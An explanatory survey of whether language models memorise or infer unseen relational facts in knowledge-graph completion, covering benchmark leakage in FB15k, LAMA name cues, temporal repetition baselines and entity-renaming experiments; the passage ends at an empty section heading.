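# Memorisation and extrapolation when language models predict unseen relational facts

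## The task of predicting a fact that was never stated

A relational fact links two things, as in "Santiago is the capital of Chile" or "Jaxon Bieber is the brother of Justin Bieber". Databases often store such facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, so the fact about the brothers becomes (Justin, hasBrother, Jaxon). A set of triples makes up a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities and whose labelled links are relations. The phrase goes back to at least 1972, but its current popularity began when Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012, according to *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020).

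No source covers every fact, so large knowledge graphs have gaps. Link prediction, also called knowledge graph completion, is the task of filling these gaps. A program receives an incomplete triple such as (Justin, hasBrother, ?) and must supply the missing entity. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) treats this as the central task on knowledge graphs because real ones are incomplete.

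A triple missing from a knowledge graph may be false or just unrecorded. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives the example of a graph with no starredIn link from the actor Leonard Nimoy to *Star Wars*. Under the closed-world assumption, the missing link means that Nimoy did not appear in the film, while under the open-world assumption he may or may not have. Link prediction presupposes the open-world assumption, since otherwise every missing triple would already count as false.

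The question "Who is Justin Bieber's brother?" can be answered from direct or indirect evidence. The triple (Justin, hasBrother, Jaxon) is direct evidence because it states the fact, and the answer is one hop, or a single step along a relation, from Justin. Without that triple, the graph may still contain (Justin, hasParent, Jeremy) and (Jeremy, hasChild, Jaxon). Neither triple mentions a brother, but together they are indirect evidence because they lead from Justin to Jaxon in two hops. Jeremy, whom the question does not name, is the bridge entity. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave this example in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* and built a benchmark from questions of this kind.

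The RAG of that title is retrieval-augmented generation. Language models learn to predict words over enormous bodies of text, a stage known as pretraining, and in the process their weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) come to hold many facts. RAG adds an outside source. In the original design, by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, a retriever searches 21 million short chunks of Wikipedia for passages relevant to the question, and a generator writes an answer from the question and those passages. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

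p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages z. The factor p(z | x) is the retriever's estimate of how relevant a passage is. The factor p(y | x, z) comes from the generator, whose own weights still shape it, so the answer never depends on the passages alone. Graph-based RAG works in the same way, except that the retriever fetches triples, or chains of them.

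### Four routes to the same answer

A model that replies "Jaxon" could have reached that answer in several ways. It may have memorised the fact from its training text, perhaps from a magazine profile of the family. It may have looked the fact up, if the context supplied with the question included the hasBrother triple. It may have guessed from the surname Bieber in the question, which is enough if the context mentions only one other Bieber with a boy's name. Or it may have extrapolated, combining the parent triple with the child triple to infer a correct answer that was stated in neither the training data nor the context.

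Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?*, illustrate the contrast between inference and memorisation with a family from *Star Wars*. A knowledge graph records that Darth Vader is Leia Organa's father and that Leia is Kylo Ren's mother, and the task is to predict that Vader is Kylo Ren's grandfather. A model could produce the same answer by combining the two facts or by recalling a sentence from its pretraining data that states the relationship directly.

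Guessing from wording is easy to underestimate because a good guess looks like knowledge. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, imagine a quiz contestant who says that the actor Jean Marais's native language is French, which is correct, and that Daniel Ceccaldi's is Italian, though Ceccaldi was a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The contestant scores 50% without showing any knowledge of either man. BERT, an early language model, gave the same two answers.

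Ruling out one explanation does little to show how a system reached a correct answer, as Lewis and colleagues' results illustrate. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. It could not have looked up those answers, but it could have memorised them, guessed them, or inferred them from clues in the documents.

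It is now fairly clear that some language models can extrapolate. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models with between about 600 million and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relationships among three entities, for instance that Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol, and then asked about a relationship that followed from them. The models received no worked examples or special training. Those above roughly ten billion parameters inferred the unstated relationship, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. They could not have memorised relationships between newly invented strings, and the strings carried no hint of nationality or family. However, both premises appeared together in a very short prompt, and the result does not show how often a model extrapolates when asked about a celebrity, where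 it could answer from memory.

### What "unseen" can mean

Researchers usually test link prediction by training a program on most of a graph's triples and having it predict the rest. A held-out triple is unseen in that it is absent from the training split, and for older methods that learn from the graph alone, this is the only sense that matters. But a language model has also been pretrained on a great deal of text, so (Justin, hasBrother, Jaxon) may be missing from the split and still appear on dozens of web pages. With RAG, the fact may also appear in the context that accompanies the question.

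A fact can be unstated in one of these senses but not in another. Deleting the hasBrother triple from the retrieved context does not change the model's weights. A newly invented family tree pasted into a prompt is absent from pretraining but visible in the context. Only a fact missing from all three places can test extrapolation, and absence from pretraining is the hardest of the three to establish. This problem was already present in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases? (2019)*, where the models whose answers varied least with the phrasing of a query were also the most likely to have seen the query sentence in training.

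A triple can also be unseen when its entities and relation all occur in training, but never in that combination. Li, Cao and colleagues (2021) note in *How Does Knowledge Graph Embedding Extrapolate to Unseen Data* that their experiments use "unseen" in this sense. Prediction involving entities that are new at test time is usually called inductive reasoning, which *Towards Unified Neurosymbolic Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (2025) defines as a separate setting.

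*Half a Link can Be Enough to Predict a Whole Link* (Gregucci, Theeb and colleagues, 2026) divides the familiar case further by splitting each test triple into a query half, (Justin, hasBrother, ?), and an answer half, (?, hasBrother, Jaxon). The answer half counts as seen if the available graph already lists Jaxon as somebody else's brother. On average across 57 benchmarks, both halves were seen in 40.9% of test triples and neither was seen in only 7.1%.

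Work on graphs with dated facts uses "extrapolation" differently. Jin, Qu and colleagues explain in *Recurrent Event Network* (2019) that a model that has observed facts from time t₀ to time t_T interpolates when it supplies a missing fact inside that range and extrapolates when it predicts one for a later time. *HiTS-CL* (2026) uses the same definition, and *FITTER* (2026) combines it with a separate distinction between familiar and new vocabulary. Under this definition, working out a sibling from parentage would be interpolation if the date fell inside the observed range, however much inference it took. Predicting that a yearly summit will meet again next year would be extrapolation, even though the model could simply repeat last year's entry. The date of a fact therefore matters much less than the source of the answer when the question is whether a model remembered or inferred it.

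### Three kinds of shared words

Lexical overlap means shared words or names, and the term covers three different situations.

A question can share words with the text that answers it. "Who is Justin's brother?" shares a name and the word "brother" with "Justin's brother is Jaxon", but only the name with "Jeremy's sons are Justin and Jaxon". A system that matches words will find the first statement more easily. Rewording that statement makes it harder to find without removing the fact, so a lower score after rewording does not necessarily show a failure of inference.

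A model can answer without any evidence for the fact when the question contains the answer. If asked who makes the Apple Watch, it can copy a word from the question. Poerner and colleagues found that in 12% of the triples in LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank questions, the subject's name contained the correct answer. For the relation "manufacturer", the figure was 81%. The surname that Justin and Jaxon share is a weaker clue of the same type, since it narrows the candidates without identifying one.

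Test data can also overlap with training data, when the model was trained on the test sentence or a close paraphrase of it. This overlap makes memorisation possible, and a reader who sees only the question and its context cannot detect it.

Each kind can supply a shortcut, a surface cue that often yields the right answer without the inference the test is meant to measure. Removing one does not remove the others. For example, a benchmark whose questions contain no hidden answers may still consist of Wikipedia sentences that the model saw in training.

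### Certain and probable inference

In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Hogan and colleagues give the example that Santiago is a capital and all capitals are cities, so Santiago is a city. Induction generalises from observed cases, and its conclusions are only probable. In another of their examples, 187 of 195 capitals have an international airport, so a newly listed capital probably has one too, with a confidence of 187/195, or 0.959. That prediction would be wrong for Vaduz, the capital of Liechtenstein, which has no international airport.

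The sibling example is almost a deduction, but it needs two more premises, because Jeremy's child could be Justin himself or a sister. If Jaxon is male and a different person from Justin, the two triples entail that he is at least Justin's half-brother. A model has to get those premises from outside the two triples.

Many of the rules behind test questions are looser than this. Zhou and colleagues extract rules from the graph automatically and keep those with a confidence of at least 0.3, where

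confidence = cases with premises and conclusion in the graph ÷ cases with premises in the graph.

In one resulting chain, the film *Annie Hall* comes from the United States, the United States contains New York, and New York's economic output is recorded in US dollars, so the film's budget was in US dollars. The conclusion is true, but the link through New York hardly explains why. A threshold of 0.3 is low, but the formula counts every unrecorded conclusion as a failure of the rule, so it understates how often the rule holds when the graph is incomplete.

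Probable inference is also hard to separate from guessing. Li and colleagues distinguish three sorts of support that training triples can give to an unseen one. There may be a path between the two entities, as when a woman's child is somebody's father and the woman is therefore that person's grandmother. The answer may be common with the relation, as Florida is a more likely birthplace than the film *Iron Man*. Or the answer may resemble known answers to the same query. For example, James Cameron is a director and screenwriter, so "producer" is a likely answer too. They measured each sort of support for the test triples of FB15k-237, a standard graph of real-world facts, and ran six link-prediction programs. All six ranked the correct answers better as each sort of support increased.

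Only the path resembles the two-hop inference about Justin. Gregucci and colleagues would call support from the relation alone a seen answer half, and a program could use it while ignoring who the question is about. Li and colleagues count all of this as extrapolation. In the stricter sense, which requires inference from other facts about the case, a good part of it is educated guessing. For example, a model that answered "US dollars" for every film would do rather well on questions about the currency of film budgets.

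### Hits@k and mean reciprocal rank

Link-prediction programs score every candidate entity and sort the candidates by score. The rank of the correct entity is one plus the number of candidates that score higher. The usual "filtered" protocol leaves other known correct answers out of this count, so Jaxon's rank stays the same if another known brother scores higher. Hits@k is the share of questions on which the correct entity ranks among the first k. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over all questions.

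Suppose the correct entities for four questions come out at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 20. Hits@1 is 1/4, or 0.25. Hits@3 is 0.5 and Hits@10 is 0.75. For the other measure,

MRR = (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20) ÷ 4 = 0.45.

MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. Moving the second answer up to first place would raise it by 0.125, but moving the last from rank 20 to rank 11 would add only about 0.01. Either measure can hide large differences between types of question. Gregucci and colleagues found that, averaged over 51 benchmarks, MRR differed by about 0.4 between the easiest and hardest combinations of seen and unseen halves, a gap as large as the overall score.

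Language models that write free text don't rank candidate answers, and the names of the measures used to score them have become unreliable. Zhou and colleagues inspected the published code of several graph-based RAG systems and found "Hits@1" results that involved no ranking. In two of the systems, the code accepted an answer if the correct name appeared anywhere in the output, so a reply that listed several candidates would have passed if one of them was correct.

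Even with careful scoring, the main difficulty is that accuracy combines answers that were memorised, looked up, guessed and inferred, without showing how many came from each. For example, two models could each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly without any context, one by remembering 70 answers and inferring 10, the other by remembering 10 and inferring 70. The second model would probably do far better on a family that nobody has written about, given only the parent and child triples.

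Comparing scores before and after a deletion gives more information, but *MissDiag* (2026) argues that a fall in score when knowledge is missing can combine the effects of the lost evidence, the system's response to that loss, and the evaluation setup.

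## Counts of test questions that can be answered without inference

An auditor can check a benchmark without access to a model's weights by comparing the test set with the training data and counting the questions whose answers already appear there or that a crude rule can answer. Scores on the remaining questions then give some idea of how much the easy ones raised the overall score. Most of the audits below tested models that are now obsolete, but the faults they found are in the data, so the same faults can inflate a newer model's score.

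### Lexical memorisation

In 2015 Omer Levy and colleagues studied classifiers that decide whether one word names a category to which another belongs, as "animal" does for "cat". Such a classifier is supposed to learn how the two words are related, but it can score well by learning only that "animal" is a typical category word and accepting any pair that contains it. This is called lexical memorisation. Randomly splitting the pairs into training and test sets does not prevent it, because the words in a new test pair can both appear in other pairs during training.

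The remedy is a lexical split, in which no word in the test set appears in the training set. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, measured its effect. Their classifier, a small neural network, had to distinguish correct pairs of an entity and its category, such as Mumbai and "city", from wrong ones. For each portion of the test set, they deleted every training pair that shared an entity or a category with it. They scored the classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted pairs that are correct) and recall (the share of correct pairs that it accepts).

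| Wrong pairs in the test | F1, words shared with training | F1, lexical split | F1 of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two entities (George Washington, Peter Behrens) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Any wrong category (Mumbai, statesman) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Wrong category of a similar kind (George Washington, astronomer) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Mixture of reversed pairs, two entities and similar categories | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

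The third row is the most worrying. On unfamiliar words, the classifier did barely better than a program that accepts every pair, which reaches an F1 of 0.67 because half of the pairs are correct. The original F1 of 0.83 therefore overstates how well the classifier knew which entities belong to which categories. The first row is much less worrying, since telling an entity from a category is easy and the classifier could still do it with unfamiliar words. The deletions also removed about a tenth of the training data, which may explain a little of each drop.

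Fares, Oepen and Velldal (2018), in *Transfer and Multi-Task Learning for Noun-Noun Compound Interpretation*, kept test compounds that shared nouns with the training data and counted them. Their models had to name the relation between two nouns, for example that a street protest is a protest located in a street. Of 1,759 test compounds, only 72 contained no noun from the training data. With one set of relation labels, the basic model's error rate rose from 23% overall to 50% on those 72. With a second set of labels for the same compounds, the error rate was 44% overall and 42% on the 72, so the absence of familiar nouns did not seem to make the task harder.

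That second result is weak evidence of generalisation, because a model can get new compounds right by choosing the most common label. In the training data, one label covered 71% of the compounds in the first set and 52% in the second. When Fares and colleagues trained a model on both sets at once, it got eight more of the 72 right under the first set, and seven of those eight had the most common label. They found correct predictions that lexical memorisation could not explain, but they could not rule out that it contributed to the overall scores.

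In knowledge graphs, a model can take a similar shortcut by choosing a usual answer for the relation, because few of the test triples that Gregucci and colleagues examined were new in both halves.

### Facts stored in both directions

FB15k is a graph of about 15,000 entities from Freebase, a large collaborative database, and for years it was one of the two standard tests of link prediction. Freebase stored many facts twice, once in each direction. For example, the triple (Barack Obama, nationality, United States) would have a reverse such as (United States, people of nationality, Barack Obama). A random split often puts one of the two in the test set and leaves the other in the training set, so a program only has to learn that the two relations are inverses. This is technically inference, but the training data already contains the fact in another form.

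In 2015, Toutanova and Chen, in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, counted the test triples whose two entities already had a direct link in the training data. The figure was 80.9% for FB15k and 94% for WN18, the other standard test, which comes from the dictionary-like database WordNet. They then built a predictor that considered only such direct links. Its mean reciprocal rank on FB15k was 0.779. The best embedding model in the same comparison reached 0.562. (Embedding models learn a list of numbers for every entity and relation and score a triple by arithmetic on those numbers.)

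Toutanova and Chen made a harder test by removing near-duplicate and inverse relations from FB15k. The new dataset, FB15k-237, has 237 relations, down from 1,345, and no pair of entities in its test set is directly linked in the training set. The embedding models did substantially better on it than the direct-link predictor.

*Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) tested how well a program could do using only reversed triples. The program treated two relations as inverses if the reversed triple was present nearly every time, with an allowance for reversals that the random split had moved out of the training set. For FB15k, the threshold was about 81% of cases. For a test triple such as (feline, hyponym, cat), the program looked for (cat, hypernym, feline) and put the match at the top of its list. If it found no match, it picked a rank at random.

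This program had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.660 on FB15k, slightly above the 0.657 of ConvE, the neural network introduced in the same paper. On FB15k-237 the program's score fell to 0.010, while ConvE's fell to 0.325. ConvE must therefore have learned something besides reversals, though less than its FB15k score suggested.

Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, counted only reversals, not all direct links, and found them in the training data for 70% of FB15k's test triples. Their simple rule ranked the right answer first for 71.6% of queries, compared with 73.8% for the best embedding model. They also argued that nobody would need to predict one direction of such a fact from the other in practice, because Freebase added both together.

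The leak also distorted comparisons between models, because FB15k scores favoured models that were good at reversing training facts. ComplEx, a newer embedding model, had a Hits@10 of 83.2% on FB15k, far above the 62.4% of its predecessor TransE. On FB15k-237, ComplEx fell behind, with 42.3% to TransE's 47.5%.

Akrami and colleagues found other redundancies in FB15k besides reversals. Some relations duplicate each other under different names. Others link every member of one group to every member of another. For example, every team in a sports league has the same list of playing positions, so it is trivial to predict that an American football team has a quarterback. ConvE's mean reciprocal rank was 0.72 on reversible relations, 0.948 on duplicates, 0.881 on relations that link all members of two groups, and 0.444 on the remaining relations.

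An audit can also miss faults it does not test for. Dettmers and colleagues recommended a third graph, YAGO3-10, partly because their reversal program scored only 0.01 on it. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, a 2020 comparison, likewise concluded from that score that the graph should not suffer from the leak in FB15k and WN18. But Akrami and colleagues found that two largely duplicate relations, playsFor and isAffiliatedTo, made up more than 63% of YAGO3-10's test set. RotatE, one of the stronger embedding models, scored 0.612 on those two relations and 0.304 on the others.

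Cleaning can introduce new faults. Dettmers and colleagues derived WN18RR from WN18 by removing inverse relations, but they left in symmetric ones such as "similar to", and the reversal program still scored 0.35. The cleaned test set also contains 212 entities that never occur in training. According to *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, this makes about 6.7% of its facts impossible to predict on any reasonable basis.

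### Repeated questions and familiar answers

Collections of questions in ordinary language have a similar problem. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three popular collections, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. They counted a test answer as overlapping if the same answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, occurred anywhere in the training set. They counted a test question as overlapping if a training question paraphrased it and had the same answer.

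An automatic count showed that between 58% and 72% of test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training data. The upper figure is for TriviaQA, which accepts nearly 14 versions of each answer on average and so has more chances of a match. Three expert annotators then looked for paraphrases of 1,000 test questions from each collection, reading up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each one. They found a paraphrase for 28% to 34% of the test questions. In a sample of 100 of these repeats, 81 differed by only a word or two, as in two questions about who played Pink in the film *The Wall*.

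Lewis and colleagues then scored existing systems separately on each part of the test. For Natural Questions, the percentages of answers that exactly matched a correct one were as follows.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
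| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

The nearest-neighbour program finds the most similar training question and copies its answer, so it cannot produce a new answer. BART and T5-11B are language models that were trained on question-and-answer pairs and answered without any documents. The last two systems retrieve passages from Wikipedia before answering.

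BART did no better overall than the copying program. About a third of the questions were repeats, and BART answered 67.6% of these correctly, which accounts for roughly 22 of the 26.5 percentage points in its overall score. For Fusion-in-Decoder, repeats account for 23 of 51.4 points, so more than half of its correct answers were to new questions. The overall scores alone don't show this difference.

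Fewer opportunities for memorisation explain only part of the fall in scores from left to right in the table. Countries, small numbers and famous people are frequent answers, so they are likely to appear in the training data. Questions with new answers therefore tend to be about more obscure things, which would be harder for any system. When RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder get a new answer right, they have usually found it in a retrieved passage. The last column therefore limits how much copying from training can explain, but it does not measure extrapolation.

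### Names that give the answer away

A model can exploit this kind of overlap only if it remembers an earlier question. In LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank benchmark, the hint is in the question itself. A filter can catch the cruder cases, such as the maker of the Apple Watch, by checking whether the answer is part of the subject's name. The question about Jean Marais is harder to catch because his name hints at the answer, "French", without containing it.

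Poerner and colleagues used BERT's associations to find such cases. For each part of a person's name, they asked BERT in which language it was a common name. If the right answer to the original question was among BERT's top three guesses for either part, they deleted the question. They did the same with cities and countries for questions about birthplace or nationality. This filter removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality. The questions left after both filters make up LAMA-UHN, where UHN stands for "unhelpful names".

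The smaller version of BERT ranked the right answer first for 29.2% of the original questions, 22.3% of those left after the first filter, and 20.2% of those left after both. Poerner and colleagues also tested a variant that replaced the entity's name with a vector learned from Wikipedia, so the model had no access to its spelling. This variant scored 29.1% on the original questions and 28.2% on LAMA-UHN. Although the two models scored almost the same on the full benchmark, names accounted for much more of BERT's score.

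Scores also fell for models with added factual knowledge. In results collected by *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), removing questions with names that hint at the answer lowered DKPLM's score on the larger part of LAMA from 32.0 to 22.9, and CoLAKE's from 28.8 to 20.4.

LAMA-UHN is limited because its filter deleted questions based on BERT's predictions. A model with different associations would need a different filter, and a larger model has probably learned more associations with names than the 2019 BERT. The filter also discards questions that a model may have answered from facts it learned in training. BERT's training data may well have stated that Jean Marais spoke French, but a correct answer cannot show this, because BERT could also have predicted French from his name.

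### Facts that repeat over time

In graphs with dated facts, much of the future is a copy of the past. Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024), in *History Repeats Itself*, turned this observation into a baseline, a deliberately simple method that anything more elaborate ought to beat. Their example is the footballer Marta, whose clubs from 2001 to 2009 are in the graph and whose club in 2010 is the question. If 2001 is year 1, each former club gets the score

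k ÷ t,

where k is the last year in which she played there and t is the year in question. Los Angeles Sol, her club in 2009, gets 9/10, and Umeå IK, which she left the year before, gets 8/10. The baseline predicts that she will stay where she is.

The latest value is a worse guide to who will win a league. For such relations the baseline adds up the weights of all the years in which a fact held and divides by the total weight of all years. In the German football example, Bayern Munich won in years 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8, which gives

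(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8) ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.51.

Wolfsburg, the most recent champion, scores only 0.9 ÷ 4.5 = 0.20. For a player with no history, the method predicts the clubs most common in the graph. The method has no training phase. Its two settings, one for how fast old facts lose weight and one for how much general popularity counts, are tuned separately for each relation.

This baseline came first or third on three of five standard datasets in a comparison with 11 published methods. Repeated facts explain much of that success. On two of the datasets, YAGO and WIKI, more than 85% of test facts had also held at the previous time step. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Completion* (2022) cites a count by Zhu and colleagues in which more than 80% of the political events in the ICEWS database between 1995 and 2019 had happened before.

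Predicting that a fact will repeat is a reasonable way to forecast. Marta's present club is probably the best guess for where she will play next year. But a benchmark on which most answers are repeats can show very little about whether a method infers new facts, even though the task is called extrapolation. Testing inference would require using Gastinger and colleagues' count as a filter and keeping only the facts with no precedent.

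### Paraphrases that exact matching misses

All these percentages depend on how the auditor defines a match. None of the three collections that Lewis and colleagues studied contains exact duplicates of a question, so a search for identical questions would have found no overlap, whereas the annotators found about 30%. Audits of large language models have commonly searched for runs of eight or more identical words shared with the training text. Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* that this method catches only unbroken copies. It would miss the similarity between a question about a tool for indicating air pressure and one about a weather instrument that measures it, although the answer to both is "barometer".

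Their alternative uses a second language model to turn each question and each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of a test example e and a training example t is then

sim(e, t) = 100 × [cos(question e, question t) + cos(answer e, answer t)] ÷ 2

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and "question" includes any accompanying passage. They called a test example unmemorisable if its closest training example scored below 60 and had no answer word in common with it. They settled on 60 by reading the most similar pairs below various thresholds until they no longer found any that a model could have exploited.

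This strict standard left 652 of 3,277 questions from DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, and 197 of 1,688 from ROPES, a test in which readers use a passage to reason about a new situation. The audit also requires a list of the training examples, which is a serious obstacle with commercial models whose pretraining data is secret.

### Available answers that models do not use

Even a perfect count would give only the number of questions a model could have answered without inference, not the number it did answer that way. BART missed almost a third of the repeated questions in Natural Questions, though its training data contained a paraphrase of each with the right answer. On FB15k, the reversal program ranked the right answer first for 65.8% of queries and the embedding model ConvE did so for 55.8%, so ConvE must have failed on some queries for which the training data held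 the reversed fact. A model that gets a repeated question right may have recalled the answer or worked it out afresh, and the count does not distinguish the two.

Memorisation can even lower a score, so overlap between training and test questions doesn't prove that a score is inflated. Hartill and colleagues cite another study led by Hartill, which removed near-duplicate questions from BART's training data. BART then did better on test questions that shared words with the removed questions but had different answers.

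The usual comparison between a full test set and its clean part is also weak because the two contain different questions, which may differ in difficulty. Hartill and colleagues avoided this by comparing two models on the same clean questions. Both were versions of BART trained on the same question-answering data, but the second was also trained on artificial exercises in simple numerical reasoning, such as finding which of several teams kicked the fewest yards. On the unmemorisable questions, the second model scored 9.0% higher on DROP and 25.7% higher on ROPES, with no significant change on the other tests.

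Those gains are better evidence of generalisation than any of the counts above, because the extra exercises contained nothing close to the test questions. BART, the same kind of model, scored 0.8% on new answers in Natural Questions, but it had to answer those from its weights alone, while DROP and ROPES supply a passage to reason from. Both versions had the same pretraining, so memorised pretraining text is unlikely to explain the improvement, although it may have contributed to both scores.

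## Experiments that change the names of entities

Researchers can test whether a model relied on remembered answers by changing the names in a graph and leaving its structure alone. For example, Justin, Jeremy and Jaxon Bieber might become Tobin, Marcus and Alden wherever they occur. The triples (Tobin, hasParent, Marcus) and (Marcus, hasChild, Alden) still lead from Tobin to his brother, so a model that can combine two facts can still find the answer. It can no longer get the answer from a remembered magazine profile of the Bieber family or from the surname.

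If a model scores just as well after the names change, it did not need to remember the original facts. A lower score is harder to interpret, because names carry other information too. Qin and colleagues' test with three-letter strings was a small experiment of this kind, with two facts in a prompt. Other researchers have renamed the entities in whole graphs.

### Shuffled names, random strings and false descriptions

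Sakai and colleagues changed the names of entities in three graphs: WN18RR, FB15k-237 and the much larger Wikidata5m, which has about 4.6 million entities. Each entity has a name and a short description, and link-prediction systems built on language models take both as input.

The first method, Virtual World, shuffles the names so that no entity keeps its own. In an example from the Harry Potter books, the Order of the Phoenix becomes "Harry Potter" and Lord Voldemort becomes "Death Eater". The descriptions change to match, so one now describes Harry Potter as a secret organisation that fights Death Eater. This description is true in the renamed graph, although it is false in the books.

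Relation names needed more care because a graph has few of them. The mathematician Johann Bernoulli was born and died in Basel, so swapping "wasBornIn" with "diedIn" would leave both facts about him intact. Sakai and colleagues therefore used a matching algorithm that rules out such swaps.

Shuffled names still have their old associations, which might mislead a model. The second method, Anonymized Entities, avoids this by replacing each name with its own random string, drawn character by character according to how often each character occurs in the real names. The other two methods also corrupt the descriptions.

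| Version | Entity names | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Real | Real |
| Virtual World | Other entities' names | Real text with the swapped names inserted |
| Anonymized Entities | Random strings | Real text with the random strings inserted |
| Inconsistent Descriptions | Real, or other entities' names | Real text that no longer fits the graph |
| Fully Anonymized | Real, or random strings | Random characters |

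Each graph had 12 altered versions, some of which changed the relation names as well as the entity names. The links were the same in all of them.

Sakai and colleagues tested four systems. SimKGC turns the question and each candidate answer into vectors, and picks the candidate whose vector points in the direction most similar to the question's. kNN-KGE gives every entity its own symbol and predicts which symbol fills the blank. KGT5 and GenKGC write out the name of the answer. The researchers trained each system on each version of the graph twice, once starting from a pretrained language model and once from random weights. With random weights, all of the system's information about the entities comes from the dataset.

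The two starting points matter because renaming could also lower the score of a model with no memories to lose. If P is the score with pretrained weights and R the score with random ones, the comparison amounts to

effect of remembered facts ≈ (P_real − R_real) − (P_new − R_new).

The first bracket is everything that pretraining adds when the names are real, including remembered facts and a general ability to read. The second is what pretraining adds when new names make the remembered facts useless. In a made-up example, a model scores 0.60 with pretraining and 0.45 without it on real names, and 0.50 and 0.45 on new names. Pretraining then adds 0.15 with real names and 0.05 with new ones, so the estimated contribution of memory is the difference, 0.10.

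### How pretraining helped and hurt

On the original graphs, all four systems had a higher Hits@10 with pretrained weights than with random ones. Scores fell when the entities got new names. Pretraining still helped in some cases with shuffled names or random strings, and Sakai and colleagues suggest that this was because the models had learned to read text in general and could apply this to the descriptions. When these two methods changed both the names and the descriptions, the systems that started from random weights did as well as the pretrained ones or better.

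The only Wikidata5m results are for SimKGC, after a single pass through the training data. According to a statistical test for outliers, the benefit from pretraining was unusually large for the original graph and for the versions in which only the relations were renamed, so pretraining helped most when the model could recognise the entities. This is the study's best evidence that remembered facts mattered, though it comes from one system.

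When the entities in WN18RR were given new names, the pretrained version of KGT5 learned poorly however long it trained, while the version that started from random weights learned to predict missing links. Sakai and colleagues conclude that relationships learned in pretraining interfered with learning new ones. But KGT5 generates its answers as text, and pretraining on ordinary language may also make random strings unusually hard to generate.

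New relation names made very little difference. According to Sakai and colleagues, the models often did not need the relation, since 58% of WN18RR's entities and 13% of FB15k-237's occur with only one relation. A simpler explanation may be that the models also relearned the relations under their new names. WN18RR has 11 relations and 86,835 training triples, so a model sees each new relation name almost 7,900 times on average, but each new entity name only about four times.

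TransE, the older embedding model, served as the control because it uses only the structure of a graph and not the entities' names. Its score is therefore the same on every version of a graph. The language-model systems with random weights did about as well as TransE or worse, which suggests that their design does not make them especially good at inferring links. Any advantage they had on the original graphs came from pretraining.

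The models could still learn something from structure alone. On the version of WN18RR with random names, relations and descriptions, kNN-KGE ranked the right answer in its top ten for 42.6% of queries, out of more than 40,000 candidates. But much of this score could have come from reversing training facts. Dettmers and colleagues' reversal program scored 0.35 on the original WN18RR, and renaming does not remove this leak.

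Sakai and colleagues conclude that language models acquire some ability to infer missing links during pretraining, but that most of the improvement in scores comes from the text of the names and descriptions. A model can also use text that it has never seen before, so this does not show that most of the improvement is memorisation. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because Sakai and colleagues ran each experiment once and their pilot runs varied by about 0.02.

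### Answers in the descriptions

An entity's description can contain the answer. Sakai and colleagues counted the test triples in which the query entity's description mentions the entity to be predicted. These made up 15.3% of test triples in WN18RR, 4.5% in FB15k-237 and 4.6% in Wikidata5m. The figure for WN18RR is probably higher because its descriptions are dictionary definitions, which often begin with the broader category to be predicted.

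With the first two methods of renaming, a model can still look up the answer in an entity's description. If the description of a cat mentions felines, and "cat" and "feline" both become random strings, the new description contains the new string for "feline". A model can find it there without knowing what either string stands for, so part of the score that remains after renaming comes from lookup.

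Sakai and colleagues recommend leaving descriptions out of future tests of inference, which seems right for that purpose. They also recommend against using pretrained weights, because a model trained on text about the test facts is in what they call a "cheat setting". This second recommendation goes too far if the aim is to learn what language models can do. By their own account, pretraining teaches some inference, and a test without pretrained weights would exclude that ability along with the memorised facts.

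Sakai and colleagues also tested two larger models, Vicuna-13B and Llama2-13B, without training them on the graphs. A search program supplied 100 candidate answers and five similar triples as examples, and each model wrote ten answers. Random guessing would include the right one 10% of the time. The models did best with the original names and much worse with new entity names, and Sakai and colleagues infer that these models were relying on pretrained knowledge. They probably were, but the test gave them little else to use. The new names appeared throughout the training data for the four trained systems, whereas these two models were given only five triples, which provided almost no basis for inferring an answer.

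### Forecasting with numbers in place of names

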